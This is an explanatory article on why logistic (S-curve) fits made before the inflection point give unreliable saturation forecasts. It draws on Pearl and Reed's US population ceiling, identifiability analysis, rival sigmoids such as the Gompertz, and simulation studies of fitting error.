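# Why logistic curves fitted before the inflection point give unreliable forecasts of saturation

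## The logistic curve and how it is used to forecast

A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that describes growth toward a limit. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as it nears the limit, which it never quite reaches. Researchers have fitted it to populations, epidemics, oil production, the spread of new products and, more recently, the measured abilities of AI systems. Several other curves have the same general shape, and all of them, including the logistic, are called sigmoids.

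Forecasters predict saturation by fitting a logistic curve to the growth so far, then reading off the level at which growth will stop and the date at which it will begin to slow. Such forecasts have a poor record when the data end before the steepest part of the curve. The curve can fit past data very well even when its predicted limit is badly wrong, usually too low.

### From exponential growth to the logistic

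Start with growth that nothing slows. If each member of a population adds, on average, the same number of new members per year, the yearly increase is proportional to the population already there:

dy/dt = r·y

Here y is the level, t is time, dy/dt is the increase per unit of time and r is the growth rate. The solution is an exponential curve, in which y doubles at regular intervals forever. With r at 0.03 per year, y doubles about every 23 years.

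Real populations run short of land or food. The logistic equation allows for this by multiplying the growth by a factor that shrinks as the level rises:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

K is the ceiling, the level that the curve approaches (ecologists call it the carrying capacity). The factor 1 − y/K is the share of the ceiling still unfilled (Tsoularis, 2001, *Analysis of Logistic Growth Models*). When the level is 1% of the ceiling, the factor is 0.99 and growth is almost exactly exponential. At half the ceiling, the factor is 0.5, so growth per head has dropped to half its original rate. At the ceiling, it is zero. This factor is the logistic curve's damping, the general term for whatever slows growth as the level rises.

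Solving the equation gives the curve itself:

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

Three numbers determine the logistic curve. The ceiling K sets how high the curve goes. The growth rate r sets how steeply it climbs, and therefore how long the whole S takes. The midpoint t0 is the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling, and changing it shifts the curve in time without altering its shape. The midpoint is also the inflection point, where growth per unit of time is fastest.

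The percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls from the start, while the absolute increase per year rises until the midpoint and then falls. So a declining percentage rate doesn't show that the midpoint has passed.

The statistician Udny Yule worked out how long logistic growth takes in a 1925 address, which Shulman (1997) reprints at length in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*. The curve takes about 4.4/r to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling and about 9.2/r to climb from 1% to 99%, where r is the growth rate. At a growth rate of 0.03 per year, that is roughly 150 years and 300 years. Yule also stressed that the curve is symmetrical, so its second half is its first half turned upside down. He thought only experience could show how far this assumption holds in the world. Other sigmoid curves do not assume symmetry. On the Gompertz curve, for example, the inflection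 point comes at about 37% of the ceiling, compared with 50% on the logistic.

The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published the equation in 1838, using the simplest term he could think of to slow exponential growth, and named the curve "logistic" in 1845. His work was forgotten until the American biologist Raymond Pearl and the American statistician Lowell Reed independently derived the same formula in 1920.

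### Why forecasters like it

The logistic curve appeals to forecasters partly because it has only three numbers to estimate, K, r and t0. Ordinary software finds them by least squares, which means adjusting them until the sum of the squared gaps between curve and data is as small as possible. Sometimes the ceiling, K, is known in advance (the share of households that own a telephone can't exceed 100%), and then only r and t0 have to be estimated.

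Logistic forecasts also seem more credible than a straight line extended from past data because the curve has a plausible mechanism behind it. Growth drives further growth until it uses up what it depends on. In an epidemic, infected people infect others until few susceptible people are left. In a market, owners of a new product win over the people around them until few potential buyers remain. Tsoularis describes how Fisher and Pry applied the equation to new technologies in this way, with y as the part of the market already captured and K − y as the part still to be won.

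The logistic curve fits completed histories very well. Tsoularis lists successful uses on yeast cultures, Peruvian anchovies, the succession of energy sources and the movement of labor from farming into industry. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, a paper largely about how sigmoid forecasts fail, agree that the retrospective fits are often impressive.

### Describing a history and forecasting one

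A good logistic fit to a finished growth history shows only that the curve can describe past growth. The data already include the plateau, so the estimated ceiling is little more than the level of the last few points. When growth is still under way, forecasters have to infer the plateau's height from how much growth has slowed so far, and rely on the formula for everything after that.

Sandberg and colleagues distinguish backcasting from forecasting, and argue that nobody can forecast a system as confidently as they can backcast it, because the data missing from a forecast are not a random sample. If a tenth of the points were missing at random along the curve, the points on either side of each gap would still constrain the fit. In a forecast, all the missing points are at one end, and the remaining points carry much information about the growth rate but little about the ceiling.

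According to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up?* (2015), Verhulst fitted the logistic curve to Belgium's population and got a ceiling of 6.6 million. He distrusted the result and tried a different form of damping, which gave 9.4 million. Both curves fit the past data well, but the second ceiling was more than 40% higher. By 2015 Belgium had 11 million people, above both ceilings.

Pearl and Reed also knew the distinction. In the extracts from their 1920 paper that Shulman reprints, they begin by conceding that a curve fitted to census counts only summarizes past changes and need not reveal any law behind them. The practical use they gave for such a curve was to estimate the population in the years between censuses, which statisticians needed to calculate birth and death rates. This modest use was descriptive, but Pearl and Reed also wanted a law, and they derived a forecast from it.

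### Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States

Pearl and Reed reasoned that a country of fixed area must have some maximum population. Growth should then be proportional both to the number of people present and to the unused capacity to support more. The logistic equation expresses this relationship. Pearl and Reed assumed that the maximum existed, listing a flat upper limit among the conditions that any acceptable curve had to meet. They could use the census counts only to help estimate where that limit lay.

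They had 13 counts, from 1790 to 1910, and did the calculation in 1919, before the results of the 1920 census were available. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, restate the result:

y = 197.27 / (1 + 67.32·exp(−0.0313·x))

Here y is the population in millions and x is the number of years since 1780, so the ceiling is 197.27 million. The fitted curve's inflection point is where 67.32·exp(−0.0313·x) equals 1, at x ≈ 134, or about 1914. That is later than all the data used in the fit and only five years before the date of the calculation. Sandberg and colleagues regard an inflection point placed close to the present as typical of sigmoid forecasts that go wrong.

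The curve describes the counts very well. It matches those of 1790, 1850 and 1910 exactly, as expected if Pearl and Reed solved for the three constants from those three points. Its largest error among the other ten counts is about 3%, in 1860.

Its forecasts were also accurate for a while. They were 1.6% too high in 1920, almost exactly right in 1930 and 3.7% too high in 1940. Pearl and colleagues then fitted a new curve to all 16 counts up to 1940, and the ceiling dropped to 184 million. The table compares both curves, as Pearl and colleagues give them, with the census counts listed in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

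| Year | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 (millions) | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 (millions) | Census count (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1920 | 107.4 | 106.1 | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | 120.1 | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | 132.8 | 131.7 |
| 1950 | 148.7 | 143.8 | 151.3 |
| 1960 | 159.2 | 153.0 | 179.3 |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |

Adding thirty more years of data made the estimated ceiling less accurate, because population growth had slumped in the 1930s and this lowered the estimate. Pearl and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether the 1940 shortfall was a passing fluctuation or the start of a new trend, or which curve would do better in 1950. The original curve was closer, though both were too low.

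In *Implications of Prospective United States Population Growth in the 1960s*, a paper he gave in August 1960, the economist Davis judged that the logistic curve had tracked the census fairly closely through 1950 but that its future course was now "wholly unbelievable". More Americans were marrying, they were marrying younger, and the baby boom had followed. About half of women aged 20 to 24 were married in 1940, compared with 70% in 1959.

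The population passed the ceiling of 197.27 million in 1967. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Population* lists estimates of 195.6 million residents in July 1966 and 197.5 million in July 1967. These figures include Alaska and Hawaii, which the 1920 fit left out. Excluding them would delay the crossing by some months. *Trump's immigration crackdown led to drop in US growth rate last year* (Schneider, 2026) reported a population of nearly 342 million in 2025, 73% above the ceiling.

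Pearl and Reed's date for the midpoint, around 1914, was also wrong. On a logistic curve the largest yearly increase comes at the midpoint and equals r·K/4, which for their numbers is about 1.5 million people. If growth had peaked around 1914, the country would never again have added many more than that in a year. The Census Bureau's table shows a larger increase in every year from 1946 to 2002, including 3.5 million in 1992. The population grew by 1.8 million even in the year to July 2025, when growth was the slowest since the early pandemic, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026).

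Pearl and Reed said their forecast would hold only if no "cataclysmic alteration" occurred in the climatic, economic or social circumstances of growth. If one did, they would fit a new curve. Such a condition is reasonable for any forecast, but it means that almost any count contradicting the ceiling could be blamed on changed circumstances. Pearl and Reed also did not say how likely such a change was, which a user of the forecast most needs to know.

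They later suggested that a population might pass through a series of logistic curves, moving on to a higher ceiling well before it reached the old one. *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* recounts this idea and notes that such a population need never plateau. The idea may well be a better account of American history, but it is a much weaker basis for forecasting, because the fitted ceiling applies only to the current stage and the curve does not show when the next stage will begin.

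The mathematician Joel Cohen attributed the problem to treating K as a constant. People clear land, find ores and invent machines, so the number of people a territory can support changes along with its population. Nautilus reports that Cohen collected dozens of estimates of the maximum world population, which ranged from under 1 billion to over 1 trillion. Pearl put the maximum at 2 billion, which the world's population had exceeded by 1930.

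More data have not settled the estimate of the American ceiling either. The Texas A&M page fits a year-by-year version of the logistic to the counts from 1790 to 2000 and gets a ceiling of 442.5 million, more than twice Pearl and Reed's number, with constants that put the midpoint in the 1970s. The fit is poor at the beginning, giving 7.8 million people in 1790, about double the true count. This ceiling may also prove wrong. *In a historic first, US population could shrink this year* (Henderson, 2026) reported on December 1 that the population could fall in 2026 and keep falling until 2028. Growth would then have stopped, at least temporarily, some 100 million short of the newer ceiling. Lower immigration would be a large part of the reason, and neither the 1920 equation nor its successor has a term for immigration policy.

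A saturation forecast estimates the maximum level, K, and the time when growth will begin to slow, t0. Pearl and Reed estimated 197 million for K and 1914 for t0. The fitting procedure would have returned a value for both parameters whether or not the 13 censuses contained enough information to determine them.

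## Why early data do not fix the ceiling

Whether a series can determine the ceiling depends mainly on how far up the curve it reaches. This is true even if growth really is logistic, nothing will disturb it, and only K, r and t0 are unknown.

### The faint trace of the ceiling in early growth

Long before the midpoint, the term exp(−r(t − t0)) in the logistic formula is much larger than 1. The 1 in the denominator then makes almost no difference, and leaving it out gives

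y ≈ K·exp(−r·t0)·exp(r·t)

This is an exponential curve with growth rate r, multiplied by the constant K·exp(−r·t0). Observations determine r from the curve's steepness and the constant from its height, but they do not determine K and t0 separately, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can give the same constant. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (2022) applies this argument to a logistic model of biological growth and concludes that early data do not determine the maximum size.

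Early growth is only approximately exponential, and its small deviation from an exponential is the only information early data contain about the ceiling. Differentiating the logistic formula shows that, if the starting level and r stay the same, a 1% change in K changes the present level, y, by roughly y/K percent. That is 0.01% when growth has reached a hundredth of the ceiling, 0.1% at a tenth, and 0.5% at the midpoint.

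Suppose a series starts at 1 and would have reached 11 by now under unlimited exponential growth. Under logistic growth, it would have reached 10.0 with a ceiling of 100 and 10.5 with a ceiling of 200. Doubling the ceiling therefore changes the latest level by less than 5%.

Even that difference is informative only if the forecaster knows r, which is rarely true. Lowering r by 2% brings the curve with the higher ceiling down to 10.0 as well, and the two curves then stay within about 1.3% of each other from the start to the latest point. If the starting level can also shift a little, the largest gap drops below 1%. Such a small change in r can nearly offset the effect of doubling K because early levels depend far more on r. In this example, a 1% change in r moves the latest level by about 2.2%, while a 1% change in K moves it by about 0.09%.

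### Calculating a ceiling from three points

A logistic curve has three unknowns, so three exact observations determine it completely, however early they are. The calculation can be done by hand, and it shows why forecasts of the ceiling from early data are unreliable.

Write z for 1/y. On a logistic curve, z equals 1/K plus a term that shrinks exponentially, so the distance between z and 1/K falls by the same proportion in every interval of equal length. For three equally spaced observations this means

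(z2 − 1/K)² = (z1 − 1/K)·(z3 − 1/K)

Multiplying out and solving for 1/K gives

1/K = (z1·z3 − z2²) / (z1 + z3 − 2·z2)

Levels of 1, 3.8835 and 13.913 give a ceiling of 100. Rounding them to 1, 3.88 and 13.91 raises the ceiling to 102, so even small errors affect the result. The table shows the effect of larger errors on this early series and on a second series from the same curve, with levels of 3.88, 39.3 and 91.2, which spans the midpoint.

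| Error in the data | Ceiling from the early series | Ceiling from the series covering the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Last level 5% too high | 258 | 106 |
| Last level 5% too low | 60 | 94 |
| Last level 10% too high | No finite ceiling | 113 |
| Middle level 5% too high | 50 | 98 |
| Middle level 5% too low | No finite ceiling | 102 |

An exponential curve through the first two levels would reach 15.08 at the third date, but the actual level is 13.91. That shortfall is the only evidence of a ceiling, and a 5% error in the third level would be more than half its size. If the third level is measured more than 8.4% too high, the shortfall disappears, growth appears faster than exponential, and the formula returns a negative K.

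Random errors of 1% in each of the three levels make 1/K uncertain by about 28% in the early series and about 1.3% in the later one. Averaging repeated measurements divides the error only by the square root of their number, so the early series would need nearly 500 independent measurements of each level to match the later one. A forecaster can't rerun the history of a country's population or a technology's sales to get them.

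Errors in the estimated ceiling, K, are also asymmetric. Measurement errors of plus and minus 5% move 1/K by similar amounts in either direction, but converting 1/K back to K makes the overestimate larger than the underestimate. The estimated ceiling can't fall below the levels already reached, but it can be infinite. Forecasters will probably discard an infinite or absurdly high ceiling and publish a low one that looks sensible. If they do, published estimates will tend to be too low even though the measurement errors are symmetric.

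Sandberg and colleagues describe a related tendency for early estimates of the ceiling to fall near twice the current level. They regard this as a fairly reasonable guess for someone who knows only that the ceiling is higher than the present level. If the probability that the ceiling exceeds some multiple of the present level is inversely proportional to that multiple, then half the probability lies below twice the present level. On a logistic curve, a ceiling of twice the present level puts the midpoint at today's date, so the low ceiling and the imminent slowdown often seen in bad sigmoid forecasts are the same error.

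Pearl and Reed's ceiling for the United States was 2.1 times the 1910 population. The three-point formula gives the same ceiling, 197.3 million, from the census counts for 1790, 1850 and 1910 (3.929, 23.192 and 91.972 million). Their data reached almost to the fitted midpoint, so the result is less fragile than in the early series above. If the 1910 count had been 5% lower or higher, the ceiling would have been about 171 or 230 million. A ceiling of 342 million, the 2025 population, would have required a 1910 count of about 107 million, 16% above the real one. Census errors can't plausibly account for that much. Most of the failure came from assuming that American growth would follow a single logistic curve.

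### The date is less uncertain than the height

The constant K·exp(−r·t0) also links the ceiling to the date of the midpoint. Early data fix this constant, so if K doubles, exp(−r·t0) has to halve, which moves t0 later by ln 2/r, the doubling time of the early exponential growth. If the ceiling is far above the data, making it ten times as high therefore delays the midpoint by only about 3.3 doubling times.

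Suppose the early series in the table doubles about once a year, with the three observations at years 0, 2 and 4. The correct ceiling of 100 puts the midpoint at year 6.6. If the last level is 5% too low, the fit gives a ceiling of 60 and a midpoint at year 5.8. If it is 5% too high, the fit gives a ceiling of 258 and a midpoint at year 8.1. The highest ceiling is more than four times the lowest, but the midpoints differ by only 2.3 years.

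So for something that grows fast, a forecaster may be able to date the slowdown fairly well while knowing little about the ceiling. But this depends on r staying constant until the midpoint, and a fit with an infinite ceiling gives no date. In the example, the midpoint comes anywhere from 1.8 to 4.1 years after the last observation in year 4, which is a wide range for anyone who has to prepare for it. The date is also less certain when growth is slow, because the doubling time is longer. At the growth rate Pearl and Reed estimated, the doubling time is 22 years.

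Sandberg and colleagues consider errors in the date of the inflection point more harmful than errors in the ceiling, because people often have to act before that point, and the exact height of a distant ceiling seldom affects what they do now.

### Identifiable in principle but not in practice

*Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes structural identifiability, which is whether a parameter can be learned in principle, from practical identifiability, which is whether it can be learned from the available data. The paper argues that a model's predictions are reliable only if its users know which parameters the data can determine, and how precisely.

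The formal test for structural identifiability, as *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models* states it, is that two different sets of parameter values never produce the same output. The ordinary logistic curve passes. A slightly different version fails. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) considers a population of cells that divide logistically and also die at a constant rate d:

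dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K) − d·y

Collecting terms turns this back into a logistic equation with growth rate r − d and ceiling K·(1 − d/r). Cells with r = 0.5, d = 0.1 and K = 125 therefore follow the same curve as cells with r = 0.8, d = 0.4 and K = 200, because both populations have a growth rate of 0.4 and level off at 100. The division and death rates can't be estimated separately, even from a perfect record of the entire curve, including the plateau.

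The plain logistic is structurally identifiable, but early data may provide almost no information about its ceiling, K, if they contain any noise.

Fisher information is a standard measure of how much information the data carry about a model's parameters. For a single unknown parameter, it is calculated by squaring the rate at which each observation would change with the parameter, dividing by the variance of the noise, and adding up the results. With several unknowns, the sum becomes a matrix, which also records how closely the effect of changing one parameter resembles the effect of changing another. The inverse of the Fisher information is a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimate. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* describes Fisher information as the curvature of the log-likelihood, a score for how well each set of parameter values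 accounts for the data. When the curvature is slight, the fit worsens slowly as a parameter moves away from its best value, so a wide range of values fits almost equally well.

On a logistic curve, a small change in the ceiling K changes the level y by about (y/K)² times as much. If the noise is equally large at every level, the information about K in one observation is proportional to (y/K)⁴. One observation near the ceiling then gives as much information about K as 16 observations at the midpoint or 10,000 at a tenth of the ceiling. If the noise is proportional to the level, these numbers fall to 4 and 100. Both comparisons overstate how informative early data are, because they treat the growth rate r and the starting level as known.

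The growth rate r affects the curve differently from the ceiling K. A small change in r moves the level y by t·y·(1 − y/K) times that change, where t is the time since the start. This effect peaks a little after the midpoint and then fades to nothing, because a population at its ceiling is the same size however fast it grew. Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues (2018), in *Supplementary Algorithms and Figures from Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability*, trace this kind of failure to identify a parameter to compensation between parameters, in which a change in one offsets a change in another. Sandberg and colleagues summarize their results for a sigmoid growth model as showing that early measurements are sensitive to r and largely insensitive to K, and that this reverses as growth passes the inflection point.

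Banks, Dediu and Ernstberger (2007) show in *Sensitivity Functions and Their Uses in Inverse Problems* that a fit can go badly wrong even when the data contain almost no noise. They generated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 17.5, a growth rate of 0.7 and a midpoint a little after time 7, then fitted the logistic formula to different stretches of it. The only errors in the data were tiny ones from the numerical solver. The fitting software searches from an initial guess, and they tried four.

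| Stretch of the curve used | Estimated ceiling (true value 17.5) | Estimated growth rate (true value 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time 0 to 1 | 10.7 to 34.2 | 0.697 to 0.704 |
| Time 1 to 15 | 17.5 | 0.700 |
| Time 15 to 25 | 17.5 | 0.55 to 1.78 |

In the earliest stretch, the level rises from 0.1 to 0.2, about 1% of the ceiling. Each fit recovered the growth rate almost perfectly, but the estimated ceiling depended on the starting guess. One of the four guesses led to an estimate of 16.9, close to the true ceiling, but a forecaster who had tried only that guess could not have known the estimate was accurate.

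Banks and colleagues also tested when extra measurements most improve the estimate of the ceiling. With 50 noisy observations spread evenly over times 0 to 25, the standard error of the ceiling was 0.107. Adding 50 more after time 12, when the curve is above 96% of its ceiling, cut this to 0.060, while adding 50 earlier cut it only to 0.100. Measuring the early part of a curve more often therefore helps much less than waiting for later data.

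Estimates of the ceiling can remain uncertain even after growth passes the midpoint. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* uses a logistic curve fitted to coral regrowth on a damaged reef, with a ceiling of about 80% of the area and a midpoint just after year 5. Simulated measurements from years 2.7 and 6.8 gave a very wide joint confidence region for the growth rate and ceiling, although the corals covered about 66% of the area by the later date. Moving some of the measurements to year 11, near the plateau, narrowed the region greatly without changing the total number of measurements.

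Fisher information describes the curvature at only one point, and a curve like the logistic can behave quite differently further away, as the jump from a ceiling of 258 to no ceiling at all suggests. *On structural and practical identifiability* (2021) calls Fisher information misleading for judging practical identifiability and recommends profile likelihood, which refits the curve for each possible value of the parameter. For the logistic, both methods show that early data determine the growth rate well but not the ceiling.

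### When the form of the damping is unknown

If growth is logistic, as assumed so far, precise enough data would in principle make the forecast reliable. Sandberg and colleagues argue that the deeper difficulty is that growth might slow in a way that a logistic curve doesn't describe.

They write the growth equation as

dy/dt = r·H(y)·y

where H(y) is a general damping function. It equals 1 when y is close to zero and falls to 0 at the ceiling. The logistic curve is the special case H(y) = 1 − y/K, in which damping increases in a straight line with the level. Nothing requires a straight line. If the population consists of groups that behave differently, or if contacts between people follow a complicated network, H can have a very different shape.

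The ceiling is the level at which H reaches zero, and the inflection point is where y·H(y) is largest. Early data show H only at levels growth has already reached, and both of these points are higher. Even at the observed levels, H is hard to measure because it depends on the growth rate at each moment, which is estimated from differences between successive noisy observations. The forecaster then has to extend H beyond the data, and the forecast ceiling depends on the shape chosen for the extension.

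To show how complete the ignorance can be, Sandberg and colleagues consider the family

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/K)

In this family, there is no damping until the level reaches half the ceiling, after which H falls linearly to zero. Below K/2 the curve is a pure exponential that does not depend on K. If the present level is 10, ceilings of 21, 200 and 2 million all imply exactly the same history, so even infinitely many perfect observations could not distinguish between them. Growth per unit of time also peaks at K/2, so damping first appears at the inflection point.

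Sandberg and colleagues defend a function with a sharp corner as a crude approximation to many real cases. Some limits, such as the size of a warehouse or the capacity of a power line, have little effect until growth reaches them. The argument also holds without a perfectly sharp corner, because if damping is very weak at first, noise will hide the trace it leaves in early data.

A common account of how technologies spread divides buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Early sales come entirely from the innovators and early adopters. If these two groups behave differently from everyone else, their purchases contain no information about how many of the others will eventually buy. The same problem appears in two simulated epidemics in divided populations, whose case counts match for 18 days and then diverge sharply.

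Even data that reach the inflection point don't fix the ceiling if H is free to vary. In another of their examples, several curves share the same logistic history up to a level of 0.5, where growth peaks in every case. After that, damping strengthens at a different rate in each curve. The ceiling is 1 if damping continues along the logistic line, but 0.67 if it strengthens three times as fast. The logistic forecast at the inflection point is therefore right only if the second half of the curve mirrors the first. Yule thought only experience could confirm this symmetry.

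### Rival curves that fit just as well

The data may not show which kind of sigmoid is the right one. In 1940 the mathematician William Feller criticized the biological evidence for a logistic law of growth. He argued that other S-shaped curves fitted the same data as well or better, so a good logistic fit was no evidence that growth obeyed the logistic equation. Uchmański (2026), in *Why I don't like logistic equation?*, cites Feller's paper for the blunter claim that the equation fits the data poorly.

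Savageau, in work on general growth equations, points out that the cumulative form of any probability distribution has the properties of limited growth, so the number of possible alternatives to the logistic is enormous. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam found that goodness of fit is an unreliable way to choose among such curves, even for simulated series where the correct curve is known.

The Gompertz curve is the most familiar alternative. Its equation is

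dy/dt = c·y·ln(K/y)

where c is a rate constant. The curve's inflection point at 37% of the ceiling follows from this equation, because y·ln(K/y) is largest at K/e, where e is the base of natural logarithms. *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* notes that the Gompertz and logistic curves have the same number of constants and similar properties as descriptions of growth data. A preference for simple formulas gives no reason to pick one over the other.

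The ceiling estimated from early data depends heavily on the choice of curve. The three-point formula also works for a Gompertz curve, with ln y in place of 1/y and ln K in place of 1/K. Applied to the same error-free early series that gave a logistic ceiling of 100, it gives a Gompertz ceiling of about 8 billion.

Both curves pass exactly through all three points, and they differ by less than 1% midway between the points. At the next two dates the logistic curve reaches 39 and 72, while the Gompertz curve reaches 46 and 143. Either curve would serve reasonably well for a forecast one step ahead, but the three points barely constrain the ceiling, since the two curves' ceilings differ by a factor of about 80 million.

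Suppose the true curve is a Gompertz with a ceiling of 100, and the early levels are 1, 5.01 and 14.29. A logistic curve fits these levels exactly but has a ceiling of 22, and the next true level is already 28. Percentage growth on a Gompertz curve starts falling early and continues to fall gradually. On a logistic curve, percentage growth falls this much only as the level approaches the ceiling, so the fitted ceiling is too low. Logistic forecasts will be too low whenever real growth slows in this way, even if the data contain no noise.

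Damping that arrives late has the opposite effect and makes the fitted ceiling too high. Precise early data from Sandberg and colleagues' family of curves would show no slowing, so a logistic curve fitted to them would have no finite ceiling. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't guarantee that ceilings estimated from early data will be too low, and how often they are has to be checked against the historical record.

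### Is the logistic a reasonable default?

The obvious defense of the logistic is that forecasters can't fit every possible sigmoid and have to start somewhere. It is simple, has a mechanism behind it, and has worked in many fields. The survey *Forecasting* (2020) goes further, presenting logistic growth as a natural law that appears wherever there is growth under competition, among products as well as organisms.

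A mathematical argument also supports assuming logistic damping. Any smooth damping function is approximately linear over a short enough range, so near zero H(y) is approximately 1 − a·y for some number a. This is the logistic form with K = 1/a. On this view, the forecaster is making the usual first approximation.

A straight-line approximation to the damping function H describes early growth well. It fails for the ceiling because it is accurate only near y = 0, while the ceiling is where H reaches zero, at the far end of the range. If the true H is (1 − y/K)², it behaves like 1 − 2y/K near y = 0, so a logistic fit to perfect early data returns about half the true ceiling. If the true H is 1 − (y/K)², damping is so weak at first that a logistic fit to the first tenth of the curve returns a ceiling several times too high. In both cases the straight line fits the available data very well.

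The mechanism supports the logistic curve better in some settings than in others. Uchmański, who is generally hostile to the equation, accepts that it follows from a model in which individuals are points moving at random and each meeting may add or remove an individual. A well-stirred culture of bacteria may come reasonably close to that. But when Uchmański modeled insects as individuals competing for food, the population could follow the logistic pattern, oscillate or die out, depending on the food supply and how much individuals differed. If the logistic is not a safe default for insects, using it for a market or an economy needs independent justification.

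*Forecasting* itself describes large S-curves as cascades of smaller ones, which further weakens the competition argument. If they are, the slowing in an early series may belong to only one of the smaller curves, as with Pearl and Reed's successive logistic stages.

Estimates from a formula with fewer unknowns vary less from one noisy sample to the next, but this helps only if the formula is about right. The logistic and Gompertz fits above had the same number of unknowns, and each gave a single definite ceiling from the same three levels. The ceilings differed only because the formulas made different assumptions about how damping would continue at levels nobody had yet observed.

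If the data can't determine the ceiling when the form of damping is left open, fitting only logistic curves doesn't extract any more information from them. The estimate looks more precise because the stated uncertainty no longer includes the other possible curves. Sandberg and colleagues call this "spurious certainty". A confidence interval from a logistic fit accounts for measurement error on the assumption that growth is logistic, but not for the chance that this assumption is wrong.

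Evidence from outside the series can help fix the ceiling. An engineer may know the physical capacity of a system, or an ecologist may have watched similar populations complete their growth and found that their curves were symmetrical. Such evidence supports the ceiling itself or the logistic form, so the early data are needed only to estimate the growth rate, which they do well. Without it, a forecaster can still use the logistic curve, but should report its ceiling alongside those from a few other sigmoids that fit equally well. For the early series in this section, the forecaster would report both a ceiling of 100 and one of 8 billion.

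## Tests on simulated data

In a simulation, researchers generate data from a curve with a known ceiling, add random noise and fit a curve to part of the result. They can then measure how far each fit misses the true ceiling. They can also repeat the test thousands of times, whereas a forecaster has only one history. Most of the studies below use the same formula to generate the data and to fit them, so the errors come from noisy and incomplete data rather than from choosing the wrong kind of curve.

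### How much of the curve a forecaster needs

In the largest of these studies, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) ran about 35,000 logistic fits on simulated data, varying the amount of noise and how much of the curve the data covered. They fitted the curves by minimizing chi-square, a version of least squares that gives less weight to data points with larger expected errors. Their rule of thumb is that the estimated ceiling has an uncertainty of less than 20%, at 90% confidence, if the data cover at least half the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%.

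*Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007) gives the confidence for this result as 95% under about the same conditions, and the number of fits as 40,000. The 1994 summary and *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020) both give 90%, so that number is better supported. At 90% confidence, about one forecast in ten misses by more than 20%, compared with one in twenty at 95%.

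Data that cover half the curve reach the midpoint, so the rule applies only at the very end of the early period. Debecker and Modis's 2020 paper reproduces a chart from the original study that shows fits to just the first 20% of the curve. The fits with lower growth rates had higher ceilings, and lowering the growth rate by 10% could double the ceiling. Debecker and Modis call the prediction of a ceiling from early measurements both the most fascinating feature of these curves and their fundamental weakness, and note that a forecast becomes more accurate only as it becomes less interesting.

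In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) got no estimate of the ceiling from early data. He used a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at time 0, and planned 1,000 fits, each to 16 randomly timed points with noise of 0.05. When the data ended at time −2, where the curve has reached 12% of its ceiling, the software stopped with an error because it had not found a best fit. It also failed with data up to the midpoint. With data up to time 2, where the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. Extending the data to time 3 narrowed the range to 0.90–1.18.

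A single failed fit can halt such a program, so Cook's result doesn't show that all 1,000 would have failed. But adding more points to the same stretch of curve did not fix the problem. A commenter on the post fitted a curve to 10,000 points before time −2, using a Bayesian method that always returns an answer. The growth rate came out between 0.91 and 1.01, but the ceiling and midpoint remained poorly determined.

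Cook's failure at the midpoint seems to contradict Debecker and Modis's rule because Cook's early data were much noisier than the rule allows. The rule assumes an error below 10% on every point, including the smallest. Cook's noise of 0.05 is 10% of the level at the midpoint and more than twice the level at time −4. Few real series are accurate to within 10% in their first years, so the rule describes favorable conditions.

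Confidence intervals don't always show when it is too early to forecast saturation, because an interval computed from early data can exclude the true curve. In *Uncertainty when forecasting s-curves*, Jeremy (2020) generated 100 noisy points along a whole logistic curve, with noise of 5% of the ceiling, and fitted only the first part. Jeremy then used a bootstrap, repeatedly shuffling the gaps between the data and the fitted curve, adding them back to the curve to make a new artificial series, and refitting. The middle 95% of the resulting forecasts formed the interval. It contained the true curve only once the data covered about 30% of the time span, when the true level was about 8% of the ceiling and had begun to exceed the noise. The post shows one simulated series for each length of data, so it doesn't establish how often the interval excludes the true curve.

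### Low ceilings from the correct model

Much of the evidence that ceilings come out too low concerns the Bass model, a sigmoid that market researchers use to forecast sales of new products. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn define it through the chance that someone who has not yet bought the product will buy it now. That chance is p + q·N/m, where N is the number of people who have already bought and m is the ceiling, the number who ever will. Multiplying by the m − N people still to buy gives the growth equation:

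dN/dt = (p + q·N/m)·(m − N)

The coefficient of innovation, p, covers people who buy independently of others, and the coefficient of imitation, q, covers those who follow earlier buyers. If p is zero, the equation is the logistic with growth rate q. If q is ten times p, the inflection point comes at 45% of the ceiling, compared with 50% on the logistic.

By the 1990s, published Bass estimates of the ceiling were often close to the number of people who had already adopted by the end of the data. If those estimates were right, researchers had often studied products just as their markets filled up. Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, tested whether the fitting method alone could produce this pattern. They simulated data from the Bass model and fitted the same model to the data by nonlinear least squares,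 the usual method. In conditions typical of marketing, the estimates of the ceiling and p could each be 20% too low, and the estimate of q 30% too high.

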